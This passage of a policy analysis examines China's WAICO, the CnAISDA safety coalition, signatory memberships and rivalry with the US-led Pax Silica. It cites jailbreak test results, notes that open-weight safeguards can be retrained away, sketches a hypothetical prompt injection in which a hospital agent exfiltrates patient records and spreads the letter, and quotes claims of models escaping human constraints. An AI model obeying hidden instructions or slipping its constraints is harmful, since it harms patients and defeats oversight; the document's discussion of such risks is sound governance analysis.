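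Analysts disagree about how significant the speech is. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says it contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but she doubts that Chinese leaders mean quite the same thing as AI safety researchers abroad. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can refer to cybersecurity, political control or a preference for domestic technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator. An emergency system built on that idea could be used to stop politically inconvenient models as well as dangerous ones.

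### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 at the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions with a shared name. Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

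When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA, its main job was to speak for China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear set up to test models itself. They give several reasons for this arrangement. A coalition spared the government from choosing one institution over the others, and it gave foreign institutes somebody to talk to without placing new requirements on Chinese developers. The government's priority was economic growth, and it probably supported CnAISDA more because it wanted to take part in international discussions than because it feared catastrophic risks.

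Some of CnAISDA's members do test models. Singer and colleagues found that their tests range from checking for content that the government considers harmful to China's image to checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of this work was sometimes unclear. One member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), invited companies to register for a new round of safety assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The testers work in separate institutions, which CnAISDA represents jointly.

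CnAISDA is not a member of the safety institute network, but it can still have contact with the network's members. On 18 July 2026, two days after the WAICO signing, CnAISDA held a closed meeting in Shanghai on how to evaluate advanced AI. More than 70 people came, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, all of which belong to the network (Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026)). Yao told them that AI safety needs open methods, shared standards and tests that others can reproduce, and the network's guide recommends much the same.

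The Tsinghua institute's account of the meeting does not mention WAICO, even though the signing had taken place in the same city that week. No public document gives either CnAISDA or WAICO a role in the other. Their closest connection is that both represent Chinese AI policy to foreigners, but CnAISDA was designed for conversations with other safety institutes, and WAICO for cooperation between governments, mostly of developing countries.

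Nothing prevents WAICO and CnAISDA from working together. CnAISDA's members could supply teachers and test methods for WAICO courses, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory is in the same city as WAICO's headquarters. If WAICO sets up a technical group, giving a seat to CnAISDA or one of its members would be the clearest sign that WAICO intends to do some safety work.

### Access to AI and the safety of Chinese models

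Critics can argue that WAICO leaves a gap in safety because it treats safety mainly as a question of fair access. This argument draws on an observation by Veronika Blablová in CEIAS's collection of expert views that WAICO frames safety and governance as the distribution of AI capabilities to states that lack them. The Chinese scholar Xiao Qian approvingly describes similar priorities in Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), writing that while much of the international debate has focused on the risks of the most advanced AI, China has stressed inequality, capacity building and access.

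*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written by visitors to the Shanghai conference, describes WAICO as an initiative for infrastructure and capacity. Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the contributors, found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of following government rules, and that regulators care most about information security and political content. If WAICO adopted those regulators' idea of safety, its members could learn to filter a chatbot's answers but not to test whether it helps with cyberattacks.

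The gap matters because WAICO may help spread Chinese open-weight models. These are cheap and easy to adapt, which makes them attractive to its members, but some have had weak safeguards. CAISI, the American institute, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The testers worked for the government of China's main rival, and DeepSeek has since released newer models. But Blablová, writing in August 2026, also cites studies that found some leading Chinese models more vulnerable to jailbreaks than comparable Western ones.

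Even good safeguards offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to remove them. Developers can instead limit what the model can do. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had curbed the offensive cyber abilities of its Kimi model.

WAICO's supporters can answer that weak safeguards are a reason to involve it. Most of its signatories are outside the safety institute network, and many will use Chinese models whatever Western governments advise. WAICO could encourage more rigorous testing, as Blablová suggests. Open weights would help, because a university in Pakistan can download a model and test it without an agreement with the developer, limited only by its skills and computers. It would also be testing the version that people in Pakistan use, in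 the languages they speak.

China has been building the expertise such a programme would need. AI Safety in China reported earlier in 2026 that the country's main AI standards body had created a working group on AI safety and that a state-backed tester had added risks from the most advanced models to its benchmark. In Shanghai, Graylin heard support for an international safety evaluation standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea he had not raised himself. He suggests that other countries take part in WAICO's technical work on evaluation, perhaps as observers.

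Official language on loss of control also became sharper in the second half of 2026. In September, according to AI Safety in China, the AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to the use of AI in biology, and the standards body published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that a runaway increase in AI's abilities could threaten human survival.

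These statements weaken the claim that Chinese officials care about safety only as a matter of access or political control, but they are much weaker evidence that WAICO will work on safety. The organization's announced priorities still did not include safety when China ratified the treaty in November. Domestic regulators can tighten rules for Chinese companies without WAICO. Xiaomeng Lu argued in a piece published by DigiChina in July that even those rules focused on applications and placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

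The evidence up to December 2026 shows a real gap and only a possible remedy. The content of WAICO's first courses could change that assessment. A week of practice in jailbreak testing, with results that participants can publish, would improve safety more than a general module on "controllable" AI.

### A hypothetical incident in Indonesia

Suppose WAICO is operating and a hospital group in Indonesia, one of its founding signatories, downloads a Chinese open-weight model. A local contractor adapts the model and turns it into an agent that handles patient records. An attacker hides instructions in a referral letter. The agent follows them, sending thousands of records to the attacker and forwarding the letter to other hospitals, where similar agents do the same.

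The hospital would probably notice first, then tell the contractor and the Indonesian authorities. The Chinese developer would have no direct way of knowing, because the model runs on the hospital's own computers. The provider of a closed model runs it on servers it controls, so it could search its records and cut off the account. WAICO's Secretariat would find out only if Indonesia told it or the press reported the attack. But if WAICO had matched the hospital with its supplier, the Secretariat might already know which other members had bought the same system, and no other international body is likely to have such a list.

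The institutes in Singapore and Britain could download the original model that day and test it quickly, as could CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But the fault might be in the contractor's changes, or in the agent's permission to send files outside the hospital. Singapore's institute has published advice on this problem that recommends testing the whole system under realistic conditions as well as the model inside it. Testers would therefore need the contractor's version and the hospital's settings, which only people in Indonesia could provide. CnAISDA could help foreign and Chinese experts find each other, though it would not run the tests itself.

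Warnings would travel mainly through channels outside WAICO. National cyber emergency teams already exchange alerts, and Indonesia's could reach its counterparts within hours. The developer could publish a notice and a corrected model, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. Southeast Asian countries also have a regional AI safety network. The World Internet Conference (2026) reports that Sam Daws of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this network a viable path for cooperation. The international network of safety institutes produces guidance on testing and has not announced a public alert service. The UN Scientific Panel could analyse the case, but probably weeks or months later.

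A hospital in Togo or Cuba using the same agent might therefore not be warned in time, even though its government belongs to the same AI organization as Indonesia's. Chinese experts have proposed ways to handle such emergencies. A report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization close to China's internet regulator, recommends cross-border early warning and shared testing platforms, according to AI Safety in China. Its emergency protocols for a catastrophe could include halting a model's deployment. Graylin writes that participants at a session in Shanghai also discussed a common way to classify incidents, a standard reporting form and agreed thresholds for urgent cases. They drew on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded while they were adversaries.

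WAICO could adopt a modest version of this without amending its treaty. The Council could ask each member to name a contact for AI incidents, agree on a short reporting form and let the Secretariat pass reports to the other members. Kenya, which belongs to the safety institute network and has signed WAICO's agreement, could share the reports with the institutes. The main obstacle would be reluctance to report. A government might not want to admit that its hospitals had been hacked, and China might not want a Shanghai-based organization to publicize the failures of Chinese models.

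## Countries in several bodies at once, and whether WAICO members act as a bloc

Kenya is the only known WAICO signatory in the safety institute network, but a few others belong to different bodies that Western governments set up. Their number matters for the common claims that a country sides with China against the United States by joining WAICO and that the members will speak and vote together at the UN.

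SESEC lists 37 signatories, with 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The table omits the 38th, which was still unnamed when 曹 and 孙 reported the new total in November, so some counts could be one too low. The table includes BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a Eurasian security and economic group whose leading powers are China and Russia. For both, it counts full members at the start of 2026.

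| Other body | WAICO signatories in it | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | 0 | None |
| GPAI | 3 | Brazil, Senegal, Serbia |
| OECD AI Principles | At least 1 | Brazil |
| Safety institute network | 1 | Kenya |
| Pax Silica | At least 1 | Kazakhstan |
| BRICS | 7 | Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, South Africa |
| SCO | 9 | Belarus, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
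| No known place in any of these | 21 | Algeria, Brunei, Cambodia, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Cuba, Dominica, Georgia, Laos, Lesotho, Malaysia, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Venezuela, Viet Nam, Zambia |

Of the bodies in the table, the SCO shares the most members with WAICO. Nine of its ten members have signed, all except India. Seven BRICS members have also signed, while India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates have not. (Saudi Arabia's status in BRICS has been unclear since the group invited it in 2023.) China evidently recruited well among governments it already met regularly, but most of the signatories, 24 of 37, belong to neither group.

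Only five WAICO signatories are known to belong to GPAI, the safety institute network or Pax Silica. Kazakhstan is the only signatory among the ten partners that Tanner and colleagues name as having joined Pax Silica in June 2026.

The table leaves out some looser ties. Georgia was one of the first countries to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, in September 2024. Cambodia is in the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process. Kazakhstan and Togo have seats on the AI for Good Global Commission, which started in July 2026. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic.

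### Three descriptions of the members

Chinese officials present WAICO as a response to the Global South. Of the 37 signatories, 30 belong to the Group of 77 and China, which is a reasonable test of whether a country is part of the Global South. The other seven are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. SESEC places Russia in Asia, so its European group is smaller than it would be on many other lists.

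African countries make up 35 percent of WAICO's 37 signatories, compared with 28 percent of the UN's members. Thirteen of Africa's 54 countries have signed, against five of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The experts who met in July 2026 remarked that few African countries had taken part, and about three-quarters, including Nigeria and Egypt, have not signed. But the remark is misleading if it means that WAICO appeals less to Africa than to other regions.

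A third description is an estimate, which SESEC passes on from a Chinese science exchange centre, that the 37 countries hold nearly half of the world's territory and population. Recent figures put their population lower, at about 3.3 billion people, or 40 percent of the world total. China accounts for 1.4 billion of them, and the other signatories hold a little under a quarter of the world's population.

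The table also gives little support to the idea that members have chosen a side. Brazil, Senegal, Serbia, Kenya and Kazakhstan have clearly not cut themselves off from Western-led bodies. It is harder to tell whether the 21 countries in the last row have chosen a side, because a country can be absent from GPAI or the safety institute network without having rejected either. The UN's advisory body on AI found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. WAICO may simply be the first AI organization that many signatories were asked to join.

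### Why governments signed

Ethiopia gave a very general reason for joining. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), its technology ministry called membership a sign of "growing commitment" to AI, to digital change at home and to working with other countries on technology. It also praised WAICO's aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair. In the quoted passages, the ministry does not mention the United States or any course or project that Ethiopia expects in return.

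Kazakhstan was more ambitious for the organization. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev came to Shanghai and, according to Xinhua, said he appreciated China's leadership and believed WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. This is a Chinese paraphrase of a guest's speech, so it may be warmer than the original. Tokayev's government had joined Pax Silica three weeks earlier. Kazakh officials have long called their foreign policy "multi-vector", meaning that the country cultivates China, Russia and the West at once, and joining both bodies fits that policy.

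Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto, its coordinating minister for economic affairs, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Airlangga also leads the national team preparing Indonesia's bid to join the OECD. His signature suggests that the government sees WAICO mainly as an economic opportunity and does not expect membership to harm its OECD application. If Indonesia joins the OECD, it will probably have to adhere to the OECD's AI principles as well.

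Serbia has a similar combination of interests. It hosted GPAI's ministerial summit in Belgrade in December 2024 and is a candidate for EU membership. Serbia can follow WAICO's voluntary guidelines for now, but if it joined the EU, it would have to apply the AI Act and drop any guidelines that conflicted with it. It therefore has little long-term room to align with other WAICO members on AI rules.

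Brazil has ties to almost every group. It belongs to GPAI and BRICS, adheres to the OECD principles and attended the G7 summit in Évian as a guest. When Forum Macao, which China founded to promote trade with Portuguese-speaking countries, reported Brazil's signature, it emphasized technological exchange, joint research and unequal access to AI. A government can sign for these reasons without wanting China to write the rules.

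The governments also sent different kinds of officials. Pakistan and Laos sent foreign ministers, while Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, only two of the eight countries that signed at the end of July, Brunei and Togo, sent ministers. Ambassadors signed for Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan and Tanzania, and a chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy in the ambassador's absence, signed for Viet Nam. The signatures are equally valid, but a government that has its embassy sign may not have given WAICO much thought, or may prefer to join without attracting attention.

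### Who stayed out

Many governments attended the Shanghai conference but did not sign. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The 37 signatories do not include India, Singapore, any G7 member, or any Gulf monarchy except Oman.

These absences contrast with the membership of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. When China launched the bank in 2015, its 57 founding members included India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Kuwait, as well as Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Canada joined later. So a headquarters in China did not by itself deter these governments. But the bank offered them loans, contracts and a share of the votes, and relations between China and the West were better then. WAICO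 so far offers training and contacts, which richer countries need less.

India is the most important Global South country that has not joined WAICO. It wants to lead developing countries on AI itself, and it hosted the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was also a founding member of GPAI and a guest at Évian. Joining WAICO would give weight to a Chinese organization that claims to serve the same countries. Indian and Chinese soldiers also fought on the two countries' disputed border in 2020. These are likely reasons for India's absence, inferred from its position and not from an official explanation.

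A difference over state control probably does not explain why India did not sign the WAICO agreement. Indonesia signed it, and Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, names both countries as democracies that increasingly use internet shutdowns, content blocking and surveillance.

The Gulf states have a more practical reason for caution. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are building very large data centres with American chips, which they can buy only with US government licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to a state-backed company in each country, subject to security conditions. Joining WAICO would not break those conditions, but it might make the next licence harder to get. Saudi Arabia also moved closer to the OECD by joining GPAI in February 2026. Oman has no AI projects on that scale, so it has less to lose.

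Singapore can get most of what WAICO promises elsewhere. It has an AI safety institute, belongs to GPAI and the international network of safety institutes, and trains officials from other countries. Its government also talks to Chinese experts outside WAICO, as it did at the closed meeting on AI testing in Shanghai.

The G7 countries would be donors more than recipients, and they already coordinate through the OECD. If they joined, they would fund and lend credibility to an organization whose stated values leave out human rights and democracy, but if they stay out, they have no vote on its Council. Observer status would let them follow its work with fewer political drawbacks.

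### Basu's argument that WAICO will prepare positions for the UN

Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University who also advises the UN Development Programme, expects China to use WAICO to build a "preliminary consensus" on AI governance and then coordinate the members' positions at the UN. He made this prediction in a Carnegie Endowment essay in May 2026, two months before the signing. In his view, WAICO would complement the UN in a way that mostly benefits China, because a small, friendly group would agree on a position first and the UN would then consider a proposal that already had dozens of supporters.

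Basu thinks Beijing used to spread its influence mainly by exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and now also wants to reshape the norms for governing technology so that they put state control ahead of individual liberties. In Basu's account, China needs other countries' approval for these to count as international norms, and the UN is the natural place to get it. Basu writes that China increasingly believes it can control the UN.

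He says developing countries might go along because Chinese equipment is often cheaper and easier to install than the Western alternatives, and Chinese training meets a real need. In his account, the exports and courses increase China's material power, while its diplomacy makes its approach to governance look legitimate. Basu also expects WAICO to expand a network that already includes a centre in Shanghai for AI cooperation with BRICS countries and another for cooperation with Laos.

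The Trump administration cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and left both the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which supports training. Basu thinks these moves give China an opening, because fewer American diplomats and American-funded groups are present to argue for other norms.

Events since May support some of this. China wants developing countries to have a larger role in setting rules. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said in October that their representation and voice must grow, according to the China News Service, and he linked this directly to WAICO and capacity building. WAICO's stated priorities also include policy consensus among members and support for the UN, so coordination before UN meetings would fall within its work. All UN groups coordinate to some extent, and EU members regularly agree on a common statement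 before they speak.

It is not yet known whether WAICO members would turn a consensus reached there into a shared position at the UN. As far as is publicly known, the treaty was not yet in force in early December 2026, so any positions the signatories shared at the General Assembly that autumn cannot have come from a Council decision. Chinese diplomats could have coordinated with them informally, but they could already do that before WAICO existed.

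The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia chair, is larger than WAICO, with about 80 countries and UN entities, according to Basu. China has already used it to make joint statements at the UN. WAICO would have fewer countries, but it would add a permanent staff and a formal procedure for decisions. Its positions could be more specific because a smaller group can agree on more, though others could also dismiss them more easily as Chinese.

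WAICO's 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, so even voting together they could decide only a fairly close vote. The General Assembly approved the UN Scientific Panel's members by 117 votes to two, and would still have approved them by 79 to 40 if 38 supporters had switched sides. Thirty-eight countries voting together could have decided the Assembly's December 2019 vote on starting work on a cybercrime treaty either way. It passed by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Russia had proposed the treaty, China supported it, and the United States and the EU opposed it.

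The number of countries on each side will matter less in the UN Global Dialogue. During the consultations on common understandings for the New York session, a group of 38 countries could press for particular wording on sovereignty or delay a paragraph on human rights, despite being far from a majority. Basu's prediction is most plausible in this kind of negotiation, where officials with a prepared text have an advantage.

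### How to tell a bloc from countries that already agree

If WAICO members do vote alike, it may be because they already agreed before they joined. BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, three weeks before Li Qiang proposed WAICO. They called for a system with the UN at its centre that respects national sovereignty and helps developing countries build capacity. Seven countries that later signed up to WAICO backed that position, as did India.

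The SCO went further. Its member states called for closer coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards" on the basis of national sovereignty, in a text that predates WAICO and is reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. WAICO's treaty uses nearly the same three-part formula for its functions. Chinese drafters may well have supplied the wording for both, but nine of the treaty's signatories had accepted it before they signed in Shanghai, which leaves less for WAICO to change.

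Thirty of the 37 named signatories already coordinate through the Group of 77 and China. If all 30 support a paragraph on training and computing access, that may reflect the older group's coordination rather than WAICO's. The Group of 77 and China's Group of Friends both left human rights out of their Geneva statements, ten days before anyone signed the WAICO agreement. Japan left them out too, so the omission is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

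A fair test would compare members with similar countries that stayed out, before and after WAICO started work. Suppose members sided with China in 80 percent of UN votes on AI beforehand and 90 percent afterwards. If non-members moved from 78 to 88 percent, something other than WAICO caused the change, perhaps American policy. If non-members stayed at 78 percent, WAICO would be a plausible cause of the members' ten-point rise. Even then, members might have moved closer to China because governments already heading that way were more likely to join.

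However, the UN adopts many AI resolutions without a vote, so collecting enough votes for a comparison like this would take years. Individual decisions may be more revealing. The strongest sign of a bloc would be a member abandoning a long-held position soon after the Council adopted a different one. For example, if Brazil stopped supporting references to human rights in UN texts on AI and used language from a WAICO document instead, its earlier views could not explain the change. Other signs would be joint statements in WAICO's name, or members voting together on a question that used to divide them.

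Military AI is one such question. In November 2023, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five. Among future WAICO signatories, Russia and Belarus voted against it, China and Iran abstained, and Brazil voted in favour. India also voted against it. WAICO's treaty covers only civilian AI, so its Council has no mandate to settle this disagreement, but the vote shows that these governments do not simply follow China on technology when their own security is involved.

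### Keeping options open

Basu doubts that China will win over the Global South. He wrote that developing countries had not endorsed the institutions Beijing proposed, even though they used its products and attended its seminars. The signing in July made part of this claim out of date, since 38 governments have now supported one such institution. The evidence still fits his other observation, that developing countries deal with China, the EU and the United States as it suits their own plans, and that many value both human rights safeguards and a strong role for the state.

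He bases this partly on the history of cyber diplomacy, in which China and Russia spent a decade trying to win over developing countries but did not fully persuade most of them. For example, Russia won the vote to start negotiations on the cybercrime treaty, but the text that the General Assembly adopted in 2024 included human rights safeguards that Western governments had demanded. Many developing countries wanted the treaty but not everything in Russia's first draft.

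Countries that belong to several bodies have reasons not to vote reliably with WAICO. Kazakhstan wants American investment in its minerals and Chinese technology for its government services. Kenya exchanges test methods with the American and British institutes. If WAICO asked either country to oppose an American proposal at the UN, its government would have to weigh what it might lose from the United States. It could also abstain or have its ambassador miss the vote, as diplomats often do.

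Membership in several bodies does not prove independence, though. Joining WAICO carries very few obligations so far, as does joining Pax Silica's nonbinding declaration or the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process. A government can join several such efforts and still lean strongly toward one side. It might even use a UN vote to please China, because it would give up nothing by voting and most resolutions are nonbinding. Such a country could buy American chips, take part in Western-led bodies and support Chinese wording at the UN.

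The signatories' dependence on China also varies. Laos has a joint AI centre with China and few alternative suppliers, while Brazil has a large economy and a tradition of independent diplomacy. SESEC asks whether WAICO's open structure will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards, and notes that most members have limited technical capabilities. A ministry without its own AI experts may accept a draft position from Shanghai because it has nothing better to propose. The training WAICO promises could therefore make a bloc less likely, since officials who understand the subject are better able to disagree.

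China would take a risk if it tried to make WAICO members act as a bloc. WAICO's Council can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, so it could adopt a position over the objections of Brazil or Kazakhstan, but the treaty gives it no stated power to make them defend that position at the UN. A member that lost several such votes might stop attending, and WAICO would then look more like a group of China's closest partners. China would probably do better to limit joint positions to subjects on which members already agree, such as access to computing power and training, though WAICO would then add few votes at the UN that China could not have had anyway.

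## WAICO as a rival to US-led and Western efforts

Critics who call WAICO a rival to American and European efforts usually make several claims at once:

1. WAICO does work that other bodies already do.
2. Governments have limited attention and will adopt only one set of rules or systems for a given job.
3. China will steer WAICO's agenda.
4. WAICO's norms will conflict with norms based on human rights.
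5. Authority will therefore move away from the existing bodies.

The conclusion rests mostly on duplication and limited attention. China's control and its norms explain why Western governments would mind if it came true.

### Duplication, attention and control

In their account of the Shanghai conference, Graylin and colleagues set out the argument that WAICO duplicates other governance efforts. On this view, China designed WAICO to set standards and make countries dependent on Chinese technology before the UN agrees on anything binding, and it doesn't want the major Western democracies to join. The account also gives the opposing view, that WAICO's agenda closely matches the Global Fund for AI that Guterres proposed, so the two could work together. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about the work itself. China has pledged 1,000 training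 places a year, which leaves plenty of officials for other bodies to train.

The claim about limited attention is strongest for technology that is hard to replace. In *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, a paper for the Israeli institute INSS, Vaknin (2026) argues that users who build applications and train staff around Chinese models will find it increasingly costly to switch. Western alternatives could then have difficulty entering those markets.

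So far, however, countries have not chosen AI systems according to the groups they join. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Token diplomacy* that Cameroon, a WAICO signatory, is piloting a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. An official in Tanzania, which signed at the end of July, is developing a national model that start-ups can build on with either Chinese or American AI. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, seems comfortable using Chinese AI for its own localized models. The argument would apply better to regulation, because a government can run two models side by side but cannot enact two conflicting laws. WAICO has not yet proposed any regulation.

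Vaknin also argues that China will steer the organization. He sees WAICO as a way to spread Chinese technology, in line with China's earlier practice of founding institutions that it leads. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and has the largest economy among the signatories, so it will have a lot of influence over the agenda even if every member has one vote.

But other members have their own plans for WAICO. Kazakhstan's president proposed a network of AI schools and research centres under it, according to People's Daily Online's *Beyond competition* (2026). China's own interests may also limit what it offers the other members. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. If Beijing restricted those downloads, WAICO's members would lose much of what makes Chinese AI attractive to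 them.

### The human rights criticism

Michael Caster heads work on China at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. In CEIAS's collection of expert views, he argues that China's multilateralism depends on "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state decides how to govern digital technology on its territory. He thinks that in practice this means deferring to state control of information and treating authoritarian technology as a legitimate alternative to systems that protect rights. In the week of the signing, China presented a position paper at the UN that defended cyber sovereignty and states' freedom to choose their AI technologies.

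Caster thinks WAICO could spread these ideas by training officials, convening governments, coordinating research and setting technical standards, which would gradually change what people accept as good practice. For example, an official who studies chatbot regulation with Chinese regulators might come home thinking that a government should normally review a chatbot's political answers before launch. Caster does not expect WAICO to impose the ideas by treaty.

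He also thinks China favours the parts of the UN system that states control. It prefers the more intergovernmental elements of the Global Digital Compact to the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society have a larger role. China has not abandoned the broader process, though. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted the results of its 20-year review of digital cooperation by consensus, so neither China nor any other government blocked them.

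WAICO has not yet published any norms or courses that anyone could compare with human rights law, which weakens the criticism. The treaty's emphasis on sovereignty is a reason for concern, but a member could still ask for a course on privacy or discrimination. The censorship built into some Chinese models is also easier to avoid than the criticism may suggest. Capelouto cites the China analyst Samm Sacks, who argues that some of these models answer questions abroad that they might refuse in China, and that users can change the restrictions in open-weight models. The concern about training officials remains, because users can't change a legal system in the same way.

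Caster's own account also makes it less likely that the existing bodies will lose authority. He writes that WAICO need not replace them. Its members could adopt China's approach within WAICO and then promote it in other forums that "remain more influential". In that case, WAICO would be one place where China prepared for a contest over norms, and the UN would keep its authority while the content of its decisions changed.

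China can already pursue that contest without WAICO. Capelouto reports that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards for facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries adopted. Beijing also led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, with support from all the major car-making powers. The surveillance standards fit Caster's concern, but the driving rules suggest that other governments sometimes accept Chinese leadership because they like the result.

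Caster still wants Europe to take WAICO seriously. He calls Serbia's signature a "wake-up call" because it lends European support to an alternative to rights-based governance. But he describes China's bid for leadership as "more aspirational than impactful" for now. That judgement is much more cautious than the claim that authority is already moving.

### Pax Silica's members and declarations

Pax Silica is the main American alternative to WAICO, though the two do different work. It covers the minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres that AI depends on, as well as AI models. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

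Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The difference is probably Taiwan, which endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and Washington encourages them to run joint projects and coordinate export controls.

A larger group, the United States and 34 partners, signed a statement on AI at the Washington summit in June. The text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, sets out three priorities: regulating in ways that encourage innovation, cooperating on supply chains and research, and helping private companies invest across borders. The signatories also plan to explore joint exports of their "AI stack", the layers of technology from chips to applications, and they support both open and closed models.

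The statement mentions the rule of law and "secure and trusted" AI but not human rights or democracy, which weakens the idea that WAICO and Pax Silica represent a simple choice between state control and human rights. Its signatories include governments with strong rights protections at home, and many have accepted such protections in other agreements. But the statement itself offers little help to a country that wants to protect its citizens from automated surveillance.

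Ten governments went further in November with the San Francisco Declaration, formally the Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity (Open Magazine, *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*). The signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They want to do more against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology. None of the ten has signed WAICO's agreement.

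### The money and the technology on offer

| American plan | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million | The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to allocate the money, working with Congress |
| Supply chain platform, starting in Panama | About $50 million, drawn from the Fund | Applications closed in August 2026 |
| Subsidies for allied governments that buy American technology | $500 million | Two senators proposed this in a bill |

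The Panama project draws on the Fund, so the amounts do not add up to a single $800 million budget. The Tribune's *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund* quotes the department's plan to spend the money on mineral extraction and processing, infrastructure and manufacturing. Three days earlier, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had said that Washington would put $250 million into a wider investment consortium and administer the pool, according to Transport Topics' *US Plans $250 Million Stake in Global Supply Chain Fund*. In December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still called the Fund "proposed" and asked how Washington would finance and monitor it.

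The Panama project shows what this cooperation would involve. The U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, a call for proposals, asks for an AI system that checks customs records for anomalies. The system would compare cargo with X-ray images and photographs, then let approved shipments use a faster customs lane. A tamper-resistant record would follow each shipment to its destination. The department wants an alternative to the "insecure" logistics platform of unnamed competitors, apparently a reference to China's LOGINK system.

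The State Department would keep close control of the project. Only American organizations can apply, and the department must approve every foreign participant. The project's stated aims include "multi-billion dollar deals for U.S. companies". WAICO's plan to match countries with AI suppliers could similarly benefit Chinese companies. But WAICO's members will have votes on its Council, while Panama has no vote on how the State Department awards this money.

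The call for proposals also lists 21 priority countries and economies, including Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Viet Nam, which have all signed WAICO's agreement. This overlap shows that the United States and China want to work with some of the same governments. It does not show that Washington accepted Indonesia's and Viet Nam's decisions to sign, because both signed after the call was published on 1 July.

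The Fund supports a wider policy of exporting American AI, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, three days before China proposed WAICO. Under his order, the government helps groups of companies sell complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security tools and applications. The Senate bill would go further by subsidizing and simplifying allied governments' purchases, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad*.

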